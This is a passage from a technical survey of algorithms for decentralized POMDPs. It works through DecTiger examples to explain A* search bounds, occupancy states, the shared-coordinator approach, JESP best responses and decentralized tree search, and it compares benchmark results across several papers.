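| DecTiger | 2 | 4 | 6 | 15 |
| Two robots on a small grid | 16 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Firefighting | 432 | 4 | 6 | 2,000 |
| Hotel booking | 16 | 2 | 9 | 2,000 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 4 | 70 | 2,000 |
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 5 | 900 | 2,000 |

The number of states is a poor predictor of how hard a problem is. Firefighting has the most states, but the team can put out the fires within a few steps and then incurs no further penalties. DecTiger has only two states, but most of an agent's history can matter, and opening a door resets the tiger's position.

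### Longer horizons with a known margin of error

These problems are tiny, and a method that manages five steps of box pushing with two robots is of little use to a warehouse. But central planners don't need the exact optimum if they can show that a policy is close to it. The full model lets them calculate both the policy's exact value and an upper bound on the value of any policy. The difference between the two is the most the team could be missing.

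Koops and colleagues use a separate A* search for each of these two numbers. The search for good policies saves effort in several ways:

- Each agent's action depends only on its last few observations, usually two or three. With a window of three, a DecTiger agent has at most eight cases to consider at each step, even at horizon 100.
- The program fixes one agent's action for one group of histories at a time, so an unfinished policy has only as many extensions as the agent has actions.
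- It limits how many unfinished policies it extends, and discards those that have fallen too far behind.
- Its estimates look closely at only the next one to three steps and use a crude figure for everything after that, such as the maximum reward at every step.

The result is a complete joint policy whose value is a lower bound on the optimum. The other search finds an upper bound by solving an easier problem in which the agents learn the true state every few steps. Each time they do, the program can discard everything that came before, so it avoids the exponential growth in possible beliefs.

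The next table compares the best policies from the policy search with the best upper bounds that any of several programs found:

| Benchmark | Horizon | Policy value | Upper bound | Largest possible shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushing | 100 | 2,433.5 | 2,453.4 | 0.8% |
| 3 × 3 grid | 100 | 94.35 | 94.38 | under 0.1% |
| Mars rovers | 100 | 244.0 | 265.7 | 8% |
| Two robots on a small grid | 20 | 14.69 | 17.13 | 14% |
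| DecTiger | 100 | 170.9 | 206.4 | 17% |
| DecTiger | 20 | 29.1 | 38.3 | 24% |

The box-pushing result is a good answer to the objection. Exact search had stopped at a handful of steps, but the policy found here covers a hundred and is provably within 1% of the best possible value. The program's three fastest settings took 9 seconds in total and came almost as close, with a value of 2,431.4.

The DecTiger results are less convincing. The shortfall of up to 24% could be due to the policy, the bound or both. At horizon 50 the policy is at least partly responsible, because better policies exist that use the last four observations, but a window of that size allows so many possibilities that the search does not find them. The bounds are also too loose, because most of the task in DecTiger is finding out where the tiger is, and the method assumes the state is revealed every few steps. At horizon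 100 it gives an upper bound of 437, while an earlier exact solver gives a much tighter bound of 206.

The margin of error is also known only after planning. Finding even approximate solutions is NEXP-complete, so a fast method can't guarantee a small error on every problem. Oliehoek and colleagues wrote in 2014 that the successful approximate methods had no quality guarantees, and that the easily computed upper bounds were too loose to help. The newer bounds are tight enough to help on some benchmarks but not on others. They also depend on correct software. Koops and colleagues found policies that beat some of the upper bounds reported for FB-HSVI, a solver based on occupancy states.

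### Small memories and many agents

Some agents have too little memory to store a long history or a large policy tree. Sinha, Geist and Mahajan (2026), in *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs*, give each agent a fixed number of memory states. The agent uses its current observation and memory state to choose an action and its next memory state. Their algorithm improves one agent's policy at a time while holding the others fixed. The team's expected reward never falls, and the algorithm converges in time polynomial in the size of the model.

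This does not contradict the hardness results, because the method guarantees only a local optimum, a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing only its own policy. The local optimum it reaches depends on where it starts. The paper illustrates this with a one-step game in which two agents each choose a or b. The team gets 2 if both choose a, 6 if both choose b, and −10 if they differ. If each agent initially chooses a with probability 0.9, the first agent expects 0.8 from a and −8.4 from b. It therefore settles on a, its partner does the same, and the team gets 2 instead of 6.

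To avoid this, the program first maximises the expectation of e^(λX), for a positive λ, instead of the expected reward X. This gives extra weight to large rewards, even unlikely ones. With λ = 1, for example, b scores about 40 and a about 6.7, so the first agent switches to b and the team reaches 6. The program then gradually lowers λ until it maximises the ordinary expected reward. It also changes each policy only part of the way at each update, so that it does not rule out some situations too early.

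Sinha and colleagues report that the method matches the leading solvers on several standard benchmarks, reaches nearly optimal values, and improves as the agents get more memory states. Its guarantee is weaker than an upper bound, though, so without an optimal value or a bound from another program, a user could not tell a good local optimum from a bad one.

Large teams pose a different difficulty because the number of joint policies grows exponentially with the number of agents. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, reduce this number for teams with groups of interchangeable agents. If swapping two agents' actions or observations doesn't change the model, a planner only needs to know how many agents follow each policy, not which ones.

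In their example, 12 such agents each have two actions and two observations. At horizon 2 each agent has eight possible policies, so there are 8^12, or about 69 billion, ways to assign them. Because the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each policy matters, which leaves 50,388 distinct cases. The two DecTiger agents are interchangeable too, but with so few agents this only reduces the number of joint policies from 729 to 378.

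Braun and colleagues had earlier counted actions and observations. This made the model smaller but the set of policies larger, because each policy had to respond to every possible count of observations. Karabulut and Braun avoid this increase by counting policies instead, and they adapt dynamic programming to work with the counts. For a fixed set of policies and a fixed number of groups, the number of combinations grows only polynomially with the size of the team.

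Counting only how many agents use each policy does not stop the search space from growing with the horizon. At horizon 3, each of the 12 agents has 128 policies, and there are still about 7 × 10^16 ways to divide the agents among them.

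## How one planner can stand in for the whole team

Multi-agent A* stores the decision rules it has chosen so far, and dynamic programming stores policy trees for the steps that remain. A central planner can store something more compact, the occupancy state, which is the probability distribution over combinations of hidden state and joint history at step t. The planner can compute it from the model and the decision rules the agents have followed up to that step, without seeing any observations. The occupancy state turns the team's problem into one with a single decision-maker, the planner, which chooses a joint decision rule at each step.

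Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (*Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, 2013) and Oliehoek (*Sufficient Plan-Time Statistics for Decentralized POMDPs*, 2013) independently proved that a planner needs no other information about the past. Control theorists had developed the same approach separately, and Oliehoek and Amato (*Dec-POMDPs as Non-Observable MDPs*, 2014) trace it to Witsenhausen's 1973 work.

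### What the occupancy state contains

Write δₜ for the joint decision rule at step t. The occupancy state gives each pair of a hidden state s and a joint history h the probability

ξₜ(s, h) = Pr(sₜ = s, hₜ = h | b₀, δ₀, …, δₜ₋₁).

In DecTiger, the agents have no histories at the start, so the first occupancy state is just the initial distribution, one half for each position of the tiger. After both agents have listened once, it has eight entries:

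| Tiger | Agent 1 heard | Agent 2 heard | Probability | Reward if each opens the door opposite its own sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | Left | 0.36125 | +20 |
| Left | Left | Right | 0.06375 | −100 |
| Left | Right | Left | 0.06375 | −100 |
| Left | Right | Right | 0.01125 | −50 |
| Right | Left | Left | 0.01125 | −50 |
| Right | Left | Right | 0.06375 | −100 |
| Right | Right | Left | 0.06375 | −100 |
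| Right | Right | Right | 0.36125 | +20 |

The first probability, for example, is 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85.

Two separate beliefs, one for each agent, would omit the correlation between what the agents hear. Each agent hears the tiger on the left half the time, so if the sounds were independent, both agents would hear left a quarter of the time. The table gives 0.36125 + 0.01125 = 0.3725, because both agents are listening for the same tiger. The planner needs this correlation to calculate how often the agents will open the same door.

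The planner now chooses among 81 joint decision rules, since each of the two agents has nine. To evaluate a joint rule, it multiplies the probability of each situation by the reward there and adds up the products. The rule in the last column is worth −12.2. At the last step, the best rule is still for both agents to listen, which is worth −2.

Once the planner has chosen a rule, it can calculate the next occupancy state. Suppose the joint history is h, the rule prescribes the joint action a = δₜ(h), and the agents then receive the joint observation o. The new entry is

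ξₜ₊₁(s′, (h, a, o)) = Σ ξₜ(s, h) · Pr(s′, o | s, a),

where the sum covers all previous states s. If both DecTiger agents listen again, for instance, the probability that the tiger is on the left and both have heard left twice is 0.36125 × 0.7225 = 0.261. But suppose agent 1 opens the right-hand door after hearing left, while agent 2 listens. The tiger's position then resets and both sounds are random, so the same entry is (0.36125 + 0.01125) × ½ × ¼ = 0.047.

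### Why the planner can forget the rest

The expected reward for the current step depends on the past only through the occupancy state, since it is the sum of ξₜ(s, h) · R(s, δₜ(h)) over all states and histories. The next occupancy state also depends only on the current one and the chosen rule. Working backwards from the last step, it follows that the best total reward still available depends only on the current occupancy state. The planner can therefore use the same kind of equation as for an MDP:

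V*ₜ(ξₜ) = max over δₜ of [ Σ ξₜ(s, h) · R(s, δₜ(h)) + V*ₜ₊₁(ξₜ₊₁) ],

with a value of zero after the last step. With two steps left instead of one, the occupancy state in the table is worth 7.19. The agents listen again, which costs 2, and can then expect 9.19 from the last step, as calculated earlier for horizon 3.

In this single-agent problem, the planner receives no observations, so each joint decision rule leads to exactly one next occupancy state. Oliehoek and Amato therefore describe the problem as a POMDP with only one possible observation. A solution is a fixed sequence of joint decision rules. The agents still react to what they observe, because the rules prescribe different actions for different histories, but they never need to know the occupancy state.

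Different past policies can lead to the same occupancy state, and the planner then needs to plan the remaining steps only once. DecTiger has nine possible first joint actions but only two possible occupancy states after the first step. If both agents listen, the occupancy state is the one in the table above. If either agent opens a door, the tiger's position and both sounds are random, so all eight entries are 0.125. Eight joint actions lead to this second state, and the planner only needs to keep one with the highest immediate reward.

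To benefit from this, the planner has to leave the agents' actions out of their histories. With the actions included, every deterministic policy would have its own occupancy state. Leaving them out loses nothing when policies are deterministic, just as with policy trees. Oliehoek counted how many occupancy states remain after two steps:

| Benchmark | Joint policies for the first two steps | Distinct occupancy states |
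|---|---|---|
| Hotel booking | about 59,000 | 4 |
| DecTiger | 729 | 20 |
| Two robots on a small grid | about 15,600 | 4,096 |
| Recycling robots | 729 | 441 |
| Broadcast channel | 64 | 56 |
| Firefighting | 729 | 729 |

After three steps of DecTiger, about 4.8 million joint policies lead to only 4,520 occupancy states. This method merges whole partial policies, whereas clustering merges histories within one partial policy. It hardly helps on the broadcast channel problem, even though clustering merges all of that problem's histories at each step.

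When Oliehoek added this check to the A* search with clustering and incremental expansion, the effect depended on the optimistic bound. On DecTiger at horizon 5, with the loose bound that assumes a visible state, the check cut the number of partial policies created from about 43,500 to 29,100. At horizon 6, with the tighter bound that assumes delayed messages, it cut the number only from 204 to 192. On hotel booking at horizon 5 with the loose bound, the check allowed the search to finish easily instead of running out of memory.

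### The shape of the value function

A planner cannot store a separate value for every possible occupancy state, because there are infinitely many, but the optimal value function has a simple shape. If we fix the decision rules for all the remaining steps, each combination of state and history has an expected future reward α(s, h) that does not depend on how likely the combination is. The value of this continuation is the sum of ξ(s, h) · α(s, h) over all states and histories, which is a linear function of the occupancy state.

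The optimal value at each point is the maximum of these linear functions. There are finitely many deterministic continuations, so the value function is piecewise linear and convex, which means its graph consists of flat pieces and never bends downwards.

DecTiger with a single step has a graph simple enough to describe, because the occupancy state is just the probability p that the tiger is on the left. Only three joint actions are ever best:

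- Both agents listen, which is worth −2.
- Both open the right-hand door, which is worth 20p − 50(1 − p) = 70p − 50.
- Both open the left-hand door, which is worth 20 − 70p.

The value is −2 when p is between about 0.31 and 0.69, and it rises linearly outside that range to 20 at p = 0 and p = 1. Convexity means that being uncertain which of two situations holds never raises the value above the average of their values. At p = 0.5, for example, the value is −2, but it would be 20 if the planner knew where the tiger was.

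Because of this shape, what a planner learns at one occupancy state is useful at others. If it finds that both agents should open the right-hand door at p = 0.9, for a value of 13, it also knows that the value at p = 0.8 is at least 6. Convexity also gives upper bounds, because the value between two points cannot be higher than the straight line that joins them.

The value function of a Dec-POMDP over occupancy states has the same shape as that of a POMDP over beliefs, so Dibangoye and colleagues could adapt an existing POMDP solver. Their program, FB-HSVI, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value function. It repeatedly follows the joint decision rules with the highest upper bound and improves both bounds at the occupancy states it visits. It stops when the bounds at the start differ by less than a chosen margin (0.01 in their experiments).

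The main difficulty is choosing a joint decision rule at each occupancy state. On DecTiger at horizon 4, a version of the program that listed all the rules took 9,164 seconds. Using a constraint solver to find the best rule cut this to 2.7 seconds. Adding two more changes, merging equivalent histories and dropping old observations where this lost nothing, cut it to 1.4 seconds. With all these improvements, the program solved horizon 10 in 66 seconds.

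These techniques are necessary because the single-agent problem is very large. At the last step of horizon 10, each DecTiger agent has 512 possible observation histories. Without merging, the occupancy state has 524,288 entries and the planner must choose among about 10^488 joint decision rules. The reduction is exact, so it leaves the problem as hard as before, but it lets the planner use methods designed for a single agent.

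The same reduction works without a shared reward. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) applies it to games between two opponents and finds that the number of decision rules is the main obstacle there too.

### A coordinator that knows only what everyone knows

An occupancy state assumes that the agents share nothing while they act, but many real teams share some information, perhaps with a delay. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) develops a more general method for such teams. In its model, each agent has some private information and can read a shared memory that is never erased.

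The method uses an imaginary coordinator that sees only the shared memory. The best action for an agent may depend on the agent's private information, so the coordinator gives each agent a prescription instead of an action. A prescription is a function from the agent's private information to its actions. The agent looks up what it has seen and takes the prescribed action.

The coordinator faces an ordinary POMDP. The hidden state consists of the state of the environment and all the agents' private information. The coordinator's action is a set of prescriptions, one per agent, and its observation is whatever the agents add to the shared memory. It therefore keeps a belief of the form

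Pr(state, all private information | shared memory),

given the prescriptions it has already issued.

Nayyar and colleagues prove that the coordinator's problem is equivalent to the team's. Any strategy for the coordinator gives the agents a joint policy with the same expected reward, and vice versa. The coordinator doesn't need to exist, because every agent can read the shared memory and work out which prescriptions it would have issued. The agents only have to agree on the strategy in advance, including how to break ties.

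If the DecTiger agents learn each other's sounds one step late and have listened twice, each agent knows both agents' first sounds and its own second sound. Each agent can therefore be in eight different situations and has 3^8 = 6,561 possible decision rules, which makes about 43 million pairs of rules. The coordinator can instead treat each of the four combinations of first sounds separately and compare 81 pairs of prescriptions for each, or 324 in total.

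If both first sounds came from the left, the tiger is on the left with probability 0.97. The best prescription is for both agents to open the right-hand door whatever they heard second, which gives an expected reward of 17.9. If both first sounds came from the right, both agents should open the left-hand door, with the same expected reward. If the first sounds differed, they cancel out, and the coordinator's belief about the tiger and the second sounds is the eight-entry table above. Both agents should then listen, for a reward of −2. The first sounds agree with probability 0.745, so the team's expected total over the three steps is −4 + 0.745 × 17.9 − 0.255 × 2, or about 8.8. This is the delayed-message bound that A* search uses at horizon 3.

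Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the occupancy state is the special case in which the shared memory is always empty. Each agent's private information is then its whole local history, and a prescription is a decision rule. At the other extreme, if the agents share every observation before they act, no agent has private information, so a prescription is just an action and the coordinator's belief covers only the hidden state, as in the pooled-information bound.

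Nayyar and colleagues show that the agents lose nothing if they all replace the details of their shared memory with the coordinator's belief together. Planning one agent's policy at a time would not reveal this simplification. If an agent's partner follows an arbitrary policy that uses every detail of the shared memory, the agent may need the same details to predict what its partner will do, so it can't safely replace them with the belief.

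### Choosing for one agent at a time

Choosing a rule for every agent at once is most of the work in planning with occupancy states. *Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (Peralez, Delage and colleagues, 2024) lets the planner choose for one agent at a time, although the agents still act simultaneously. In DecTiger, the planner first chooses agent 1's decision rule for the current step, then chooses agent 2's in light of it. In principle this loses no reward, because finding the best second rule for each possible first rule and comparing the resulting pairs gives the same best pair as searching all the pairs together.

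Between the two choices, the planner uses an intermediate occupancy state that also records the action agent 1 is about to take. The environment changes and the team receives its reward only after the planner has chosen for the last agent. A problem with n agents and horizon T therefore has nT planning steps. At horizon 10, two-agent DecTiger has 20 steps and a five-agent version has 50.

In return, each choice becomes much simpler. If the planner fixes the partner's rule and everything that happens later, it can find an agent's best action for each local history separately. After one sound, it compares three actions for each of two histories, or six options instead of 81 joint decision rules. After three sounds, it compares 24 options instead of about 43 million joint rules.

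These figures are for one linear function, which represents one way of continuing the plan. An exact value function may need many of them, because the partner's rule is part of the continuation. Peralez and colleagues show that the time for one update in their method is proportional to the number of linear functions stored and polynomial in the size of the occupancy state, whereas an update for all agents at once can take doubly exponential time in the worst case. The occupancy state still grows exponentially with the number of steps, so their method doesn't contradict the hardness results.

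Their program, a version of the oSARSA algorithm, keeps only one linear function per planning step. It then chooses an agent's rule by finding the best response to the current rules for its partner and for later steps. This could trap the program in a poor local optimum, such as both agents always opening the right-hand door. To avoid this, the program sometimes tries rules from random or simple policies, and it sometimes accepts a worse plan, though less often as the run continues. With enough time it will get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but nobody can say in advance how long that will take.

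Peralez and colleagues compared this program with a version that chooses for all agents at once. Each had an hour on a single processor core, and the table shows the best result of three runs:

| Benchmark | Agents | Horizon | One agent at a time | All agents at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 2 | 100 | 170.9 | 169.3 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 100 | 2,366.2 | 1,895.2 |
| Mars rovers | 2 | 100 | 255.2 | Out of time |
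| Recycling robots | 2 | 100 | 308.8 | 308.8 |
| Recycling robots | 4 | 10 | 108.9 | 106.0 |
| Recycling robots | 7 | 10 | 185.5 | Out of time |
| Tiger with more agents | 3 | 10 | 11.3 | Out of time |
| Tiger with more agents | 5 | 10 | 2.4 | Out of time |

The advantage is largest with many agents. With seven recycling robots, the version that chooses for all of them at once ran out of time even at horizon 2.

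With two agents, the new policies are competitive with the best that Koops and colleagues found, but not always better. The new policy for DecTiger at horizon 20 is worth 30.4, up from 29.1, which reduces the largest possible shortfall from 24% to 21%. For the Mars rovers at horizon 100, it falls from 8% to 4%. But Koops and colleagues found better policies for box pushing at horizon 100, worth 2,433.5, and for two robots on a small grid at horizon 20, where theirs is worth 14.7 and the new one 14.0.

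The program doesn't calculate an upper bound, so its results alone don't show how close the policies are to optimal. At least one policy was not optimal. With five agents in the tiger problem, the program found a policy worth 3.84 at horizon 4 but only −5.43 at horizon 8. The agents could have followed the first policy and then listened four times, with a reward of −2 each time, for a total of −4.16.

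### What the planner has to know

Every number in the occupancy state comes from the full model. In the DecTiger table, the 0.5 comes from the initial state distribution and the 0.85 comes from the observation function. The planner also needs the transition function to account for the tiger's position resetting when a door is opened, and the reward function to compare decision rules. It can plan without observations only because it has all these probabilities.

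An error in the model can lead the planner to choose a bad policy. Suppose the agents hear the correct side only 75% of the time, but the planner's model uses 85%. At horizon 3, the planner would still choose the policy described earlier and calculate its value as 5.19, but the true value would be −6.12, slightly worse than never opening a door.

With a simulator instead of a model, the planner could only estimate the probability of each combination of state and histories. It would run the chosen decision rules many times and count how often each combination occurs, which requires a simulator that reveals the hidden state and every agent's observations. In 1,000 runs, a combination with probability 0.01125 would occur about 11 times, and its estimated probability would typically be off by about 30%. Any particular longer history is much less likely, so most of the half a million combinations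 at the last step of horizon 10 would never occur in that many runs.

Garrido-Merchán describes the occupancy-state reduction as a planning tool that becomes a learning tool only under additional assumptions. The name oSARSA can be misleading, because SARSA is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for agents that don't know the model. In the experiments by Peralez and colleagues, the planner knew the full model and used it to calculate each new occupancy state exactly. Other methods that use occupancy states learn from samples, but they have to approximate those states.

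## The case for dividing the planning among agents that share a model

A team that relies on one central planner has no policies if the planner fails, and it can't replan during a mission without a connection to it. Agents that do their own planning avoid both problems. Czechowski and Oliehoek (2020), in *Decentralized MCTS via Learned Teammate Models*, list robustness, a lighter computational load and no communication overhead as benefits. They compare the approach to human teamwork, where people mostly plan individually and at the same time, and mention uses in robot soccer, traffic intersections and warehouses.

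Agents that plan separately still need to predict one another, and a shared model of the problem gives them a basis for doing so.

### The same planner on every machine

In the simplest scheme, every agent runs the same deterministic planner on the same model. They all compute the same joint policy, and each executes its own part. In DecTiger at horizon 3, both agents would search the 4.8 million joint policies and find the pair of policy trees with value 5.19. They don't need to exchange messages, and if one computer fails, the other still has the whole plan.

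This is still central planning, although no central machine does it, and it saves no work. The agents could split the candidate policies between them and compare results, but two machines would only halve the work, while adding one step to the horizon multiplies the number of DecTiger policies by more than 40 million.

The agents also need identical inputs. Suppose one DecTiger agent has the correct model, in which listening is 85% accurate, but in its partner's model listening is only 70% accurate. At horizon 3, the first agent computes the usual tree and opens a door when its two sounds agree. The second computes that opening a door is never worth the risk, so it always listens, and the team earns −0.28 instead of 5.19.

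A common starting belief matters even more, especially for replanning. Suppose each agent has heard one sound and plans the last step as if its partner shared its belief. An agent that heard the tiger on the left opens the right-hand door, expecting its partner to do the same and the team to earn 9.5. But its partner also acts on its own sound, and opening doors this way is worth only −12.2, compared with −2 for listening.

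Even with the same model and the same belief, agents can choose different optimal policies. Suppose the DecTiger agents must each open a door without having listened. Their expected reward is −15 whether they both open the left door or both open the right. If one agent's program returns the first solution and the other's returns the second, they open different doors and get −100, even though each has carried out its part of an optimal joint policy.

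The agents can solve this with a fixed rule for breaking ties, such as always taking the first optimal policy in an agreed numbering. The cleaning robots that Czechowski and Oliehoek use as a baseline have such a rule. When several robots stand on the same square, the first by identifier assumes it will go to the best destination, the second to the next best, and so on.

Agents built by different people may have no agreed rule. Research on zero-shot coordination looks at how such agents can work together at their first meeting. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two strangers each choose a lever and earn a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth. A central planner would pick any of the nine for both agents, but strangers who each picked one of the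 nine at random would match only one time in nine. They do better with the tenth lever because it is the only one they can both single out.

That paper's method, other-play, looks for policies that still work if the partner has relabelled interchangeable parts of the problem. The DecTiger tree for horizon 3 already has this property, since swapping "left" and "right" throughout leaves it unchanged, whereas the rule "always open the right-hand door" lacks it because the swap changes which door is opened.

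### Taking turns to find a best response

Agents can divide the work properly if each plans only its own policy. The algorithm of Nair and colleagues, Joint Equilibrium-based Search for Policies (JESP), starts from any joint policy and improves one agent's part at a time:

1. Fix the policies of all agents except one.
2. Treat the remaining agent's task as a POMDP whose hidden state includes the other agents' observation histories.
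3. Compute that agent's best response by working backwards from the last step.
4. Move on to the next agent, and stop when no agent can improve the team's reward.

The second step deals with the problem that a belief about the tiger is not enough. With two agents, agent 1 keeps a belief B(s, h₂) over the state and its partner's observation history. It knows the partner's policy π₂, so for each possible history it knows the joint action a = ⟨a₁, π₂(h₂)⟩. After its own action a₁ and observation o₁, the new belief is

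B′(s′, (h₂, o₂)) ∝ Σ B(s, h₂) · P(s′ | s, a) · Pr(o₁, o₂ | a, s′),

where the sum covers all previous states s.

Suppose two DecTiger agents start with the policy of always listening, worth −6 at horizon 3. Agent 1 revises its policy first. Because agent 2 will never open a door, agent 1's best response is to listen twice and then open a door if the sounds agree. This raises the team's value to −0.28.

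Agent 2 now plans against agent 1's new policy. If agent 2 has heard the tiger on the left twice, it has the following belief before the last step, with agent 1's possible histories grouped by the action they lead to:

| Tiger | Agent 1 will | Probability | Reward if agent 2 opens right | Reward if agent 2 listens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Open right | 0.701 | +20 | +9 |
| Left | Open left | 0.022 | −100 | −101 |
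| Left | Listen | 0.247 | +9 | −2 |
| Right | Open right | 0.001 | −50 | −101 |
| Right | Open left | 0.022 | −100 | +9 |
| Right | Listen | 0.008 | −101 | −2 |

Opening the right-hand door is worth 11.1 on average and listening is worth 3.7, so agent 2 should open the door. If the two sounds it hears disagree, opening either door is worth −42.3, so it should listen. Agent 2 therefore ends up with the same tree as agent 1, and the team's value rises to 5.19, the global optimum.

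A different starting point can lead to a much worse result. Suppose both agents start with a policy of opening the right-hand door at every step, for an expected total of −45. The tiger's position resets each time, so neither agent learns anything about it. If one agent listened instead, the expected reward for that step would fall from −15 to −46, and if it opened the left-hand door, the reward would fall to −100. JESP changes only one agent's policy at a time, so it stops there.

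JESP guarantees that the team's expected reward never falls and that the result is a local optimum, also called a Nash equilibrium, but it doesn't limit how far that result is from the best joint policy. Nair and colleagues found that, with the second DecTiger reward table at horizon 2, JESP sometimes stopped at an expected reward of −4 when the optimum was 20. Restarting from other random policies recovered the optimum.

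In return, the method is fast. At horizon 3, a version of JESP that searched one agent's policies exhaustively took 318 seconds and evaluated about 7,000 policies, compared with about 4 million for a search of all joint policies. The dynamic programming version took less than a millisecond at that horizon and 30 seconds at horizon 7, on a computer from the early 2000s.

The optimum of −6 that Nair and colleagues report for the first reward table at horizon 3 is doubtful. It is the value of always listening, and the example above shows that this policy isn't even a local optimum with the rewards and probabilities they print.

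Nair and colleagues ran JESP as a central planner, which they note avoids the question of which local optimum the agents should choose. If two agents ran it separately from different starting points, one could settle on always opening the left door and the other on always opening the right, which would give them a joint reward of −300 over three steps.

The agents could instead divide the work by taking turns computing their best responses and sending each other the results before they act. At horizon 3, such a message contains only seven actions. Agents without a model can also take turns, learning their best responses from samples.

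The agents do have to take turns computing best responses. Suppose agent 1 always opens the right door and agent 2 always opens the left. If both compute a best response at the same time, each switches to the other's door, and they still disagree. They can repeat this forever, getting −100 every time. If only agent 1 switches, they agree and get −15.

Dividing the work does not remove the exponential growth with the horizon. Before the last step of DecTiger at horizon 10, an agent's belief over the state and its partner's history can have 1,024 entries. With two partners, it can have more than half a million, because the agent must consider every combination of their histories.

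### Planning one step at a time during the mission

Agents can also replan at every step as they act, choosing only the next decision rule instead of a whole policy. *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* (Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues, 2004) replaces the full problem with a series of small Bayesian games. In a Bayesian game, each player has private information and chooses an action for each form that information could take. Here, the private information is the agent's local history.

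Every agent can solve the same game in parallel. They all know the model and the decision rules chosen so far, so each can calculate the occupancy state ξ. They then choose the joint decision rule δ that maximises

Σ ξ(s, h) · [ R(s, δ(h)) + F(s, δ(h)) ],

where F is a rough estimate of the reward from later steps. Each agent looks up its own history in the chosen rule and takes the action it finds there. What an agent has actually heard affects which action it looks up but not the game it solves. This is how the agents can replan in agreement even though their own beliefs differ.

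Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues suggest QMDP as one estimate of F. It assumes that the agents will see the true state from the next step on. In DecTiger, a team that could see the tiger would earn 20 at every remaining step, whatever it did now. F is therefore the same for every action, and the agents maximise their immediate reward. At horizon 3 this is optimal, and the agents listen twice, open a door if their sounds agree, and earn 5.19.

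At horizon 4 they do the same and then listen at the last step, for a total of 3.19. The optimum is 4.80, which the team earns by listening three times and opening a door only if all three sounds agree. The one-step method misses this policy because its estimate assigns no value to a third sound.

Emery-Montemerlo and colleagues describe the resulting policies as locally optimal with respect to the chosen estimate. This guarantee is limited, since a poor estimate can produce a poor policy. The agents must also break every tie in the same way, because a single mismatch would give them different occupancy states from then on.

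The method can handle larger problems and run on real robots. Emery-Montemerlo's later dissertation, *Game-Theoretic Control for Robot Teams* (2005), saved more computation by grouping similar observation histories, and let robots communicate when the expected gain justified the bandwidth. The resulting controllers ran in real time on simulated and physical robots playing tag.

### Tree search with learned models of teammates

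When every machine solves the same game, each one still has to consider every agent's actions. Czechowski and Oliehoek instead let each agent search over only its own actions and predict its teammates' actions with a learned model. They assume every agent can see the full state, which removes the problem of hidden histories. They leave extending the method to Dec-POMDPs for future work, so their results are evidence about coordinating separate planners and only indirectly about Dec-POMDPs.

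Each agent uses Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of actions by simulating many possible futures. The agent has a simulator that takes a joint action and returns a sample of the next state and reward. In each simulation, the search picks the agent's own actions, and the learned models supply the teammates' actions. At each point in the tree, the search chooses the action with the highest

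Q + c · √(log N / n),

where Q is the action's average reward so far, N is the number of visits to that point and n is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. With four robots that have five actions each, the search has five options at each point instead of the 625 joint actions.

The models of teammates come from a training loop:

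1. All agents act in simulated episodes, each using its own tree search.
2. A neural network learns to predict each agent's action from the state.
3. One agent replaces its old models of its teammates with the new ones, while the others keep theirs.
4. The loop repeats, with a different agent updating its models each time.

The agents take turns, as in JESP, but each uses tree search instead of computing an exact best response, and a neural network instead of its partner's exact policy. Czechowski and Oliehoek prove that the team's expected reward rises until the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, provided the networks copy the agents perfectly and the searches are long enough. Neither condition holds exactly in practice.

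They tested the method on robots that clean a factory floor in ten steps. In the simplest case, two robots had eight pieces of litter to collect on a 6 × 4 grid. At first, each robot used a hand-written model which predicted that the other would clean the larger piles. Both therefore went for single pieces, and they collected about 5.5 pieces on average. After one robot learned what the other really did, the average rose to about 7.9.

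Four robots starting in the middle of a 7 × 7 grid also improved. At first they all headed for the biggest piles, but they learned to spread out, with nearly optimal results. When new litter appeared at random, the robots did better than the baseline in the first three rounds of training, but further rounds sometimes made their performance worse. Czechowski and Oliehoek attribute this to imperfect learning.

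These gains are probably larger than a typical user would see, because the researchers chose test layouts where they expected the hand-written models to fail. They report that those models are already close to optimal in more ordinary layouts. The robots need no communication once trained, but their planning is not fully independent, because the training data come from episodes that record every robot's actions.

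### When the agents' beliefs have drifted apart

When a team that shares only some of its observations replans, it can plan from what everyone knows and ignore private observations, or each agent can use its own information and risk disagreement. Rafaeli Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, try to use the private information while controlling the risk of disagreement.

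Their method is for two agents that know the same model, start with the same belief and can exchange data when necessary. An agent first lists everything its partner might have observed but not shared. For each possibility, it works out which joint action would be best if the two pooled their data. This gives the probability that each joint action is best. If the highest probability is at least 1 − ε, for a chosen ε, the agent selects that action. Otherwise, it communicates.

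The agent then repeats this reasoning from its partner's side, for each thing the partner might have seen, to find the probability that the partner will select the same joint action. The method gives both the probability that the choice is the best one for the pooled data and the probability that both agents will make it. "Best" refers to a sequence of actions fixed in advance, regardless of later observations.

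In DecTiger, suppose each agent has heard one sound and there is one step left. If an agent heard left, the probability that its partner also heard left is 0.745. The best joint action is for both to open the right-hand door if the partner heard left, and for both to listen if it heard right. With ε = 0.3, opening the right-hand door passes the test. The partner also chooses this action with probability 0.745, since it would open the left-hand door if it had heard right.

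The policy is the one with an expected reward of −12.2, even though both probabilities look acceptable, because the agents open different doors about a quarter of the time. A guarantee about the probability of agreement does not limit the loss when the agents disagree. With ε = 0.2, the test fails, so the agents share what they heard, which raises their expected reward to 12.8 if communication is free.

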